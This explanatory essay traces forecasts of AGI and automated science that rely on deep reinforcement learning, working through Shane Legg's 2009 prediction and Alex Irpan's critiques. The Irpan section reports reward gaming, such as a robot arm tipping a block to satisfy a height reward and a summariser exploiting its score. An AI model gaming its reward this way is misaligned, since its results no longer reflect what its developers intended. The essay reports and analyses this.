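# Forecasts of general intelligence and autonomous science from deep reinforcement learning

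## What these forecasts predict and how reinforcement learning enters them

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights) chooses the actions or estimates their value. Since 2009, researchers, forecasters and companies have predicted that this training will help produce either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive tasks, or AI that does scientific research on its own. Many gave dates, which start in the 2020s, and some forecasts allow for dates in the next century. The dates vary partly because people disagree about the technology, but much of the variation arises because they are dating different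 events or quoting different numbers from similar forecasts.

### How reward turns into skill

Researchers call the learner the "agent" and call whatever it acts on the "environment". At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a single number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. Reward often comes late. A chess player, for example, may make forty moves before winning or losing. Many methods therefore also estimate the value of a situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on.

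Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show the whole process. A program playing X stores one number for every board position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Positions with three Xs in a row get 1, lost and drawn positions get 0, and all the others start at 0.5. The program usually makes the move that leads to the highest number. Now and then it moves at random, because otherwise it would never find out about moves it had not tried. After an ordinary move it shifts the number for the earlier position part of the way toward the number for the later one:

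new V(earlier) = V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

Here V is the stored value and α is a small step size, say 0.1. If a position worth 0.5 leads straight to a win, its value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. In a later game, a position that leads to that one rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, the credit for winning spreads back toward the opening moves, although nobody told the program which moves were good.

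A table like this works because tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions. Backgammon has around 10²⁰, and no program will ever visit more than a small fraction of them. Deep reinforcement learning can replace the table with a neural network that takes a position as input and outputs a value. Adjusting the network's weights after one position also changes its estimates for similar positions, so the agent can apply what it learns to situations it has never met.

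The work that made the combination famous came from the London company DeepMind. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven 1980s video games from the screen image and the score alone. The input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The output was one number for each joystick action, an estimate of the future reward that would follow it. The update is a close relative of the tic-tac-toe rule. The estimate for an action moves toward a target,

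y = r + γ × (the highest estimate among the next actions),

where r is the reward just received and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between target and estimate.

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and the data change whenever the player's habits change. These problems can make a network's estimates badly wrong. Mnih and colleagues addressed them by storing the last million steps of play and training the network on random samples from them. With the same design and settings in every game, the method beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

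### Learning from experience and learning from human data

Forecasters have two different uses of reinforcement learning in mind. In one, the agent produces most of its own training data by acting, as the Atari player did. The best-known advocates of this approach are David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) list its successes in Go, chess, poker, StarCraft II and the cooling of data centres. They concede that its main failure was that agents which mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward did not progress to open-ended problems where the reward is hard to define.

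The other use begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of human-made data, mostly text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. At first, developers used it mainly to make language models helpful and harmless, and the reward came from a second model trained to imitate human judgments of which answer was better. Developers have since turned to verifiable rewards, which a program can compute by checking the result, such as whether code passed its tests or an answer was correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the mechanical change is small, since a checking function replaces the second model and much of the rest stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training with verifiable rewards as now the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents.

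Pretraining enables a model to write working programs some of the time, which gives reinforcement learning successes to build on. A network with random weights would almost never write a working program, so it would receive almost no reward to learn from.

The two approaches overlap. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. Silver and Sutton count it as a success for learning from experience, and most of its data did come from experience, but it built on the human proofs. The distinction still matters for predicting dates, because a forecast based on experience depends on how fast agents can learn from the world, while one based on language models depends on how much reinforcement learning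 can improve a system already trained on a great deal of human knowledge. Evidence for either forecast is therefore only weak evidence for the other.

### From a training method to a date

Most of the forecasts share a skeleton, even where their authors do not lay it out:

1. The learning method is general, so what works on today's tasks will work on most others.
2. Enough computing power will be available.
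3. People, or the systems themselves, can supply suitable tasks and rewards.
4. AGI, or automated research, will therefore arrive at about the time these ingredients do.

The case for generality rests partly on history. In 2019 Sutton published an essay on the "bitter lesson", which The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises as the claim that the biggest advances have come from systems that improve themselves using massive computation and little built-in knowledge. But the record is uneven. TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing itself, reached a superhuman level in the early 1990s, yet Mnih and colleagues recount that early attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. They were wrong, as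 reinforcement learning later mastered both chess and Go, but this took about two decades, long enough for a forecast to fail even if its reasoning about the method was sound.

The claim about computing power requires both a supply of chips and a known relation between computation and ability, which has been hard to determine for reinforcement learning. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that a large increase in reinforcement learning would push the horizon to eight hours by August of that year. The horizon did not reach eight hours by then, and progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump.

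*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as it used to be, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Faster progress supports short forecasts, but this speed-up comes mostly from AI helping with AI research, which a simple extrapolation of computing power leaves out.

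Forecasts of automated science look most doubtful where they depend on suitable tasks and rewards. Checking a sum is easy, but checking whether an idea improves a language model requires training a model, which *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) identifies as a limit on scaling up reinforcement learning for such tasks. It proposes having a model predict the gain from an experiment, using that prediction as the reward, and running real experiments only occasionally to keep the predictions accurate. If a long task is rewarded only at the end, every step gets the same credit, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that training then cannot separate the useful steps from the redundant or mistaken ones. In fields that are new to the model, successes may be so rare that there is little to reinforce, a problem that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls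 particularly severe. Human graders could fill some of these gaps, but Silver and Sutton object that an agent whose reward is a person's opinion of its plan cannot discover strategies that the person undervalues. All three 2026 papers propose fixes, so these engineering problems may well be solved, but a forecast still has to estimate how soon.

Even if everything so far holds, forecasting a date requires a threshold and a rate. One threshold is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does. The rate matters at least as much. If the threshold is a thousand times the current horizon, reaching it takes about ten doublings. Greenblatt put the doubling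 time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Ten doublings take 5.8 years at the slower pace and 3.7 at the faster one, whereas doubling the threshold adds seven months at most. Forecasts built on exponential trends can therefore shift sharply. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's even-odds date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, three months after the group had published its model.

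### The events being dated

Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder whose own forecasts date back to 2009, distinguishes between weaker and stronger senses of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, his "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including the invention of new scientific theories. In his proposed test for progress, a system must pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

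Other definitions are harder still to meet. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One large survey asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which adds physical labour and cost to the definition. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad timelines* (2026), defines his milestone by its consequences, as AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but hard to locate from within the mist. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 had already argued that current systems qualify as AGI.

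Forecasts of an automated AI researcher concern a narrower ability. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI systems alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Reaching it would not directly show ability in law, medicine or chemistry. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because it could be set to work on building better AI. That may be right, but it is a separate forecast from the arrival of a SAR.

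Autonomous natural science requires a system to choose the question, run the experiment and judge the result. A system that runs experiments superbly on questions people give it automates the laboratory work but leaves part of the science to people. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that operate telescopes or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. In their examples, rewards arrive at very different speeds. An agent looking for a stronger material could get its reward within minutes or hours from a simulator's measurements of tensile strength, while one trying to reduce global warming would have to track carbon dioxide levels in the actual atmosphere.

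The Atari player shows how a system can reach one milestone but miss a similar one. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues produced a learning method that reached expert play in several different games without redesign. But as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained on one game could not play another well, so the result could fairly be called either general or narrow. A SAR would raise the same disagreement, since it might outdo every human at designing training runs, where the experiments happen inside computers, and still be unable to run a chemistry laboratory.

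There is also a gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than three years. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give dates that are years apart.

### How to read a forecast

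A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, and several numbers can summarise the result. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The mean is the probability-weighted average date. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the event happens before the interval starts and a 10% chance that it happens after the interval ends.

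The mode, median and mean of an AI forecast tend to lie far apart, because the event cannot happen before today but could happen very late. Ord's example is Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI from early 2026. Its mode was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, and in November 2026 he and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The mean is the most sensitive of the three to very late dates. If 2028, 2029, 2030, 2040 and 2075 are equally likely, the median is 2030 and the mean is about 2040. If there is any chance that the event never happens, the mean is not finite, which is a good reason to prefer medians.

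Confusing modes with medians has led to inaccurate news reports. Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The year in the title was his mode for AGI, and his median was already 2028. By January 2026 his median was the end of 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the old mode with newer figures based on medians, which made the delay look longer than it was. A scenario that gives each step its most likely duration will also usually finish too early, because a step can run years late but can finish only so early.

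A forecast may be a model's output or the forecaster's overall judgment, and the two can differ. In January 2026 Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, put his own median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than his model's.

Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they urged the industry to pause or slow down. If companies or governments took that advice, 2027 could end without a SAR and the forecast would remain untested. Even without a slowdown, a year without the predicted system would be weaker evidence against a forecast than most readers expect. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, for example, put the odds at nearly three to one against TED-AI arriving by the single most likely year.

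## Shane Legg's 2009 forecast of human-level AI in the 2020s

In 2009 Shane Legg was a postdoctoral researcher studying neuroscience in London. He had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. He reviewed his predictions on his blog at the end of each year, and in the December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for "roughly human level AGI". Few of his colleagues took such ideas seriously. In podcast excerpts transcribed in *DeepMind* (2022), Legg recalls people in the field rolling their eyes and walking away. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and has repeated the forecast, with small changes, ever since. He also wrote down his reasons, which can be checked separately from the date.

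### Fast computers and a borrowed design

Legg began with a graph of the speed of the fastest supercomputers over the previous fifty years, in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). The speeds came from LINPACK, a test that times a machine as it solves large systems of linear equations. Extending the trend, he predicted about 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms. Faster machines would also help with the algorithms, by speeding up the search for them and by making less efficient ones good enough.

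Legg did not estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, so the graph supports the claim that hardware would be plentiful but does not imply a date. The date had to come from his view of the algorithms, a view he based on the brain.

Legg had spent the year among neuroscientists, and he thought the brain was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". He described it as having two main parts, a reinforcement learning system and the cortex, the folded outer layer, which builds layered models of sensory input and of what the body can do. He believed scientists already understood the first part fairly well. He called the cortex the tough part and expected neuroscientists to be of little help with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning researchers would solve this part independently. He thought that within ten years some descendant of deep belief networks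 or similar methods would be powerful enough to "fill the role of cortex within an AGI". A deep belief network is a stack of layers in which each layer learns to model the patterns in the one below.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The kind of reinforcement learning that Legg saw in the brain is temporal-difference learning. The tic-tac-toe rule, which moves the value of one position toward the value of the next, is a simple case. In general the learner computes an error,

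δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now),

and then changes V(now) by α × δ. The symbols mean the same as in the tic-tac-toe and Atari rules. The name refers to the difference between predictions made at successive times. The learner does not have to wait for the final outcome, because each new prediction can correct the one before it.

Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable moments and that a second later a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let all values start at 0. On the first trial, the light produces no error. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0.5, because the monkey can now expect juice, and the juice produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After many trials, the light is worth 1, so the whole error occurs at the light and the expected juice produces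 none. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error when it was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

Cells that release the chemical dopamine behave in much this way. Wolfram Schultz had recorded from them in monkeys, and in 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out the similarity. Early in training the cells fire when the juice arrives. Later they fire at the signal that predicts it, and they briefly stop firing if the juice doesn't come. Dayan was Legg's supervisor in 2009, and Legg recommended his papers on dopamine to readers of the blog.

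Several algorithms use this kind of error, and Legg thought there was evidence for three of them. Q-learning updates an action's value as if the best available action will come next, which is the rule the Atari player used. Sarsa uses the action the learner actually takes next. In actor-critic methods, one component estimates values, and its errors train another component that chooses actions. Legg expected the question to clear up "in the next year or so".

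People had often told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He replied in the comments under the post that the brain is a working general intelligence and uses reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can be part of a working design. He argued that such hints shrink the space of designs to search exponentially. If each hint ruled out half of the remaining designs, ten hints would leave about a thousandth of them. This is a good argument for including reinforcement learning in an AGI design, but a much weaker one for a date, since nobody knew how large the space was to begin with, and Legg himself thought neuroscience had least to offer on the hardest component.

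### The Halloween scenario

Two months before the post, Legg had presented a more dramatic version to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, recorded the final slide. It assumed that by the early 2020s:

- desktop computers with a petaflop of power (10¹⁵ FLOPS) would be widely available
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms that "explain and replicate deep belief networks"
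- scientists would understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well

Legg expected many groups to be working on brain-like designs by then. Some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops. An almost human-level system might then suddenly become superintelligent, and Legg expected that there would be no practical theory of how to make it safe. This was the nightmare the title referred to.

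Legg cited the program MC-AIXI as evidence that general learning methods were making progress. It approximates AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent devised by his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. MC-AIXI had learned tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors, small mazes and a version of Pac-Man with no built-in knowledge of good play, and checkers was next. These results were modest compared with the human-level AI that Legg forecast in about fifteen years, and on his slide he left the intermediate steps to the research groups.

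### What "2028" means

In the December post, Legg gave his forecast for human-level AI a mode of about 2025, a mean of 2028, and a 90% credibility region of 2018 to 2036. He had been saying 2025 for ten years. When he wrote out his beliefs more systematically, he found that the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the mean.

At the end of 2011 he restated the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. A log-normal distribution suits waiting times because it excludes negative values and has a long tail on the late side. If T is the wait in years, the logarithm of T follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

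mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2).

Legg did not say where his curve started, but the end of 2011 is a natural choice. Counting to the beginning of each year, the mode is then 13 years away and the mean 16. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ:

e^(1.5σ²) = 16/13, so σ² ≈ 0.138 and σ ≈ 0.37.

The median is 13 × e^0.138, or about 14.9 years, which falls near the end of 2026. Measuring from the end of 2009 gives almost the same result. A mean of 2028 is therefore not the same as a 50% chance by 2028. On the fitted curve, the chance of arrival is about 57% by the start of 2028 and about 64% by the end of that year.

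In a 2011 question-and-answer post on the forum LessWrong, Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The fitted log-normal curve would give roughly 2021, 2026 and 2036 for the same probabilities. The 50% dates are close, but the 90% dates differ by fourteen years, so the curve implies much more certainty than Legg's forum answers do.

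Later accounts have merged these versions. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, from December 2025, Legg confirmed that he still put the odds at 50-50 by 2028 and said the figure was on his blog from 2009. The 2009 post gives 2028 as the mean of his forecast, rather than as the year by which the odds reach 50-50.

### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, wrote the first comment on the 2009 post. He asked whether other people with similar ability and knowledge would predict similar dates, and thought they would not. If they disagreed, he argued, Legg could not assign 90% probability to an eighteen-year window without a good explanation of why they had reached different conclusions. Shulman did not dispute the central date.

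Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. The handful he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who had strong credentials in both AI and neuroscience and disagreed very strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that Tenenbaum approached the matter from cognitive science, which Legg thought was unlikely to help. When asked, Legg said he had not read a lot of cognitive science and that what he had seen struck him as shaky and speculative.

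Shulman had the stronger argument in this exchange. Legg explained the disagreement by narrowing the group of people whose opinions counted until most of those left agreed with him, and he dismissed cognitive science, a field he said he barely knew. He may have been right about the field, but a 90% range has to allow for the chance that such judgments are wrong.

The wider record of AI forecasting also supported caution. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions and found that experts disagreed considerably and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. The most common guess was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, and Legg's forecast fit this pattern, with a mode about 15 years away and a mean about 18. In surveys of researchers a few years later, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level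 AI were 2022, 2040 and 2075, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. Half of the probability in that forecast lies after 2040, well outside Legg's 90% region.

Legg told TIME in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had both thought his prediction "pretty crazy". By then both expected human-level AI within five to twenty years. Their change of view is good evidence that Legg's central date was more reasonable than most experts believed in 2009. It is weaker evidence for his narrow range, because a forecaster can get the central date right and still give too narrow a range.

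### How the premises fared

Legg's forecast that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁸ FLOPS was about two years early, a good result for an extrapolation of more than ten years. The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached about 0.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS on the LINPACK benchmark, and the American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. His figure of 10²⁰ before 2030 looks much less likely on the same test, since the fastest machine at the end of 2025 reached about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. But LINPACK requires high-precision arithmetic that neural networks do not need. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, reach 10²⁰ in theory, and xAI had a cluster of that size in 2024, so the hardware for training AI arrived ahead of Legg's schedule.

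Desktop computers fell short of the petaflop that the Halloween scenario assumed. The blog post mentions a PC whose two graphics cards managed around 10¹³ FLOPS. Two of the best consumer cards of 2022 reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ at the same precision, a sixth of a petaflop. The shortfall made little difference, because the systems that mattered came from companies with large data centres.

The temporal-difference account of reinforcement learning in the brain is still the standard one, so Legg was right about the outline. He was too optimistic about the details, since neuroscientists did not settle within a year or so which of the three algorithms the brain uses. The basic account has also met challenges. In 2022 a group at the University of California, San Francisco reported dopamine measurements in mice that better fitted another rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to its likely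 causes.

Legg expected large, layered generative models, networks that learn to produce data like their training data, to serve as a substitute for the cortex. This was his boldest premise and, in substance, his best. By the end of 2019 such models existed as early language models, but they were too weak to stand in for a cortex. Much stronger ones followed over the next few years. The successful design, the transformer, was not among the methods Legg listed. Google researchers introduced it in 2017.

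In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Legg compared a language model's weights to the synapses of the cortex and the text in its context window to working memory. He said models lacked the kind of memory that the hippocampus provides, which lets a person hear a name once and recall it the next day. He also returned to AIXI, saying that one can build a general agent by adding search and a reward signal to a superb predictor. Developers of language models have proceeded in roughly that order, so the overall plan of combining a learned model of the world with a reinforcement learner has held up better than most of the specific techniques.

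In 2011 Legg added a prediction that a proto-AGI would exist by the end of 2019. He meant a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the deadline, researchers had built systems that learned each ability but had not combined them. The usual candidate is DeepMind's Gato, announced in May 2022, a single transformer with about 1.2 billion weights that handled some 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, holding a conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato nearly fits Legg's description, but it came more than two years late, did not process sound, and learned by imitating recorded behaviour, much of it from separate agents trained with reinforcement learning. It also falls short of a test Legg proposed in 2011, when he was asked for a sign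 that human-level AI was within five years. He suggested a machine that learns a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfers its understanding between them. Gato could play many games with one set of weights, which the 2013 Atari player could not, but copying other agents' play is weak evidence of understanding that transfers.

Legg was also right to expect that nobody would have a practical theory of safe AI by the early 2020s. In 2023 he gave a 70% chance that researchers would solve the problem by 2028, which implies that he thought it was still unsolved.

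Legg's 2009 post discusses computing power at length but does not discuss the growth of data. He told Patel that he first formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that it rested on exponential growth in both. In this account, the growth would reward anyone who found algorithms that could use both, and during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This describes what happened better than the argument from the brain does. Legg may well have believed it all along, but it deserves less credit as a prediction because the post left out the growth of data.

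### A fixed date and a looser target

Legg's forecast dates have been unusually stable, as have Richard Sutton's. The largest departure was in early 2022, when Legg said on DeepMind's podcast that he had always felt there was about a 50-50 chance of AGI "somewhere around 2030-ish", and that if it did not come within a decade, it might take three decades. By 2023 he had returned to a forecast of 2028.

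It is unclear whether Legg was still predicting the same thing, because the 2009 post does not define "human level". His thesis had defined intelligence mathematically as performance across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. He told Patel that this definition left open how to measure simplicity, and that he had come to see human intelligence in a human-like environment as the natural reference point. He therefore took AGI to mean a machine that can do what people can typically do, a standard he was calling "minimal AGI" by December 2025. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, which would be 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028.

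Legg's forecast has hardly changed if "human level" in 2009 meant what a typical person can do, but he has postponed it by several years if the term meant the whole range of human thought. The wording of the 2009 post fits the typical-person reading at least as well, and he gave that definition in 2023, before he was using two dates, so there is little reason to think he weakened the definition to protect the forecast.

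Legg's expectations of what would follow human-level AI have changed more clearly. In the Halloween scenario, an almost human-level system could become an unpredictable superintelligence as soon as someone ran it on a big enough computer. In 2025 Legg told Google DeepMind's podcast that minimal AGI would not necessarily revolutionise the world, because the typical person is not a Mozart or an Einstein, though he still expected superintelligence eventually.

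Legg's forecast also became bolder over time because he kept the date fixed. The log-normal curve fitted to his 2011 numbers gives a 43% chance of AGI by the end of 2025. Once those years passed without AGI, someone using that curve should have spread their probability over the later years, which moves the median to the middle of 2030. To say "50% by 2028" in December 2025, Legg needed new evidence that AGI was nearer than he had once thought. The obvious source is language models, since he told Patel in 2023 that something fundamental had changed: researchers now knew how to build models with some degree of understanding and could scale them up.

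In late 2025 Legg still saw clear gaps in AI models. They were poor at learning new skills over weeks on a job, and they could fail to tell which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away. He expected minimal AGI in about two years, but allowed for anything from one to five. In September 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company considered AGI close, which implies that the company thought AGI had not arrived by the most likely year in Legg's original forecast. Others think AGI has already arrived, and Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny its arrival.

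If human-level AI does not arrive by 2028, that would be only weak evidence against Legg's forecast, because the fitted curve gives more than a one-in-three chance of a later date. Legg joked to Patel that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, even though he had only ever said 50%. The 2009 post is easier to test because its 90% region ends in 2036.

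## Alex Irpan's doubts about deep reinforcement learning and changing dates for AGI

Legg thought that scientists already understood reinforcement learning fairly well and that building a substitute for the cortex would be the hard part of AGI. Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google Brain, had almost the opposite worry. His February 2018 essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* argued that neural networks had become good at perception but that training them by trial and error was still wasteful and unreliable. The essay gives no date for AGI. Irpan gave dates in later posts, and he moved them earlier for reasons that had little to do with reinforcement learning.

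### The victories in games

Irpan wrote his essay during a series of famous wins for deep reinforcement learning. In 2015 DeepMind tested an improved Atari player on 49 games, and it reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. AlphaGo, which learned from records of human games and then by playing itself, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In late 2017 AlphaZero, which learned without human games, starting from only the rules, outplayed the strongest existing programs at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). After the essay, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, and later that year DeepMind's AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players at StarCraft II.

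Success at each game overcame an apparent obstacle. Go has far too many positions for a program to search them all. Dota and StarCraft also hide much of the map, and a match takes thousands of decisions. OpenAI mastered Dota largely by running an existing algorithm on far more computers, which suggested that harder problems might also be solved with more computing power.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a November 2018 talk that near-term AGI was a serious possibility, and OpenAI Five was among the results he presented. Irpan (2024) recalls that Sutskever cared about self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, because it turned computing power into data, so a developer who could buy more computers would not run out of training data. Irpan agrees that this worked, but only in game-like environments with at most a few hundred objects, a reliable reward, and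 a simulator that could reset easily and run faster than real time. This is the main weakness in using success in games to predict AGI, since very little human work comes with a fast simulator and a score.

### What Irpan objected to

Irpan's first complaint was about sample efficiency, meaning how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Rainbow, one of the best Atari methods of 2017, needed about 18 million frames per game before its median score across 57 games matched a human's. At 60 frames a second, that is about 83 hours of play for games that most people pick up within minutes. This was still a big improvement on the previous record of 70 million frames, and DeepMind's 2015 method had not reached the human level after 200 million.

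OpenAI Five used far more experience on a much harder game. OpenAI put its training at about 45,000 years of simulated Dota over ten months, while a professional with 20,000 hours of practice has played for a little over two years. Irpan accepted that this inefficiency hardly matters where experience is easy to generate, as it is in games, but he thought most real-world settings were different.

Rewards were another problem. A robot rewarded only for finishing a task may never finish it by chance. Designers therefore also reward partial progress, but the agent may then learn something they did not want. In one 2017 experiment, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward for lifting depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. Researchers at Salesforce trained a text summariser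 to maximise an automatic score for summaries. It scored highest among the models they compared, but its summary of a motor-racing story was fragmented, and they chose another model.

Even with a sensible reward, an agent can get stuck on a poor strategy. Irpan showed a simulated two-legged cheetah, rewarded for speed, that learned to move forward on its back. He guessed that it first learned to fall forward for some reward, then to flip for a little more, and that learning to run would then have meant giving up a method that already earned reward.

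Agents also adapted too closely to the conditions they trained in. In a laser-tag experiment, two agents that had trained together hunted each other competently. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, the skill disappeared, although the runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The seed could also determine whether an agent learned anything. Irpan trained a program to balance a simulated pendulum in ten runs with identical settings. Three runs failed, a failure rate that the field still counted as working.

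These problems made each other worse. A researcher whose agent had learned nothing had to repeat the run several times to tell whether the cause was a bug, poor settings or bad luck, and each run might take a million steps.

Irpan still believed that deep reinforcement learning could work. Its successes tended to share a few conditions: almost unlimited experience, a simplified problem, self-play, and a reward that came quickly and was hard to cheat. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar fit this list well, so they are weaker evidence against the essay than they might seem. When OpenAI Five won in 2019, it was still playing a version of Dota limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

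One success on his list was closer to research. Google researchers had used reinforcement learning to design neural networks, with each design's accuracy as the reward, and got state-of-the-art designs after 12,800 attempts. Irpan thought this worked because even a one-point gain in accuracy gave the learner useful feedback, and because the reward measured what the researchers wanted.

The essay also lists possible solutions, including faster hardware, rewards learned from human ratings, and learned models of the environment. Another was to use reinforcement learning only to fine-tune a system that had already learned in some other way, as AlphaGo had from human games. Developers of language models later used this approach successfully. Irpan did not estimate how long that would take, beyond telling people to ask again in a few years.

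About two years later Chen Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, replied that researchers had tackled most of these problems with new methods that needed less experience, could learn from human preferences, and produced agents that coped with conditions they had not met in training. The post pictures OpenAI's Rubik's Cube project, in which a robot hand trained in simulation learned to handle a real cube. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, was less impressed by that project. He thought the hand coped with reality because people had spent about a year working out which features of the simulator to vary at random. If he was right, every new skill might need a similar amount of human work, and the result is weak evidence of how soon general agents would arrive.

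### Three sets of dates

In the same 2020 post, Irpan defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (at least 95%) economically valuable work. He gave his 2015 probabilities and his updated ones, which he revised again in January 2024. He also estimated what share of the progress toward AGI would come from computing power and what share from better ideas.

| Forecast made | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Progress credited to computing power |
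|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | not given | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| August 2020 | 2035 | not given | 2045 | 2070 | 65% |
| January 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 80% |

Irpan admitted that the exact years came from gut feeling. His reasons for changing them are more useful.

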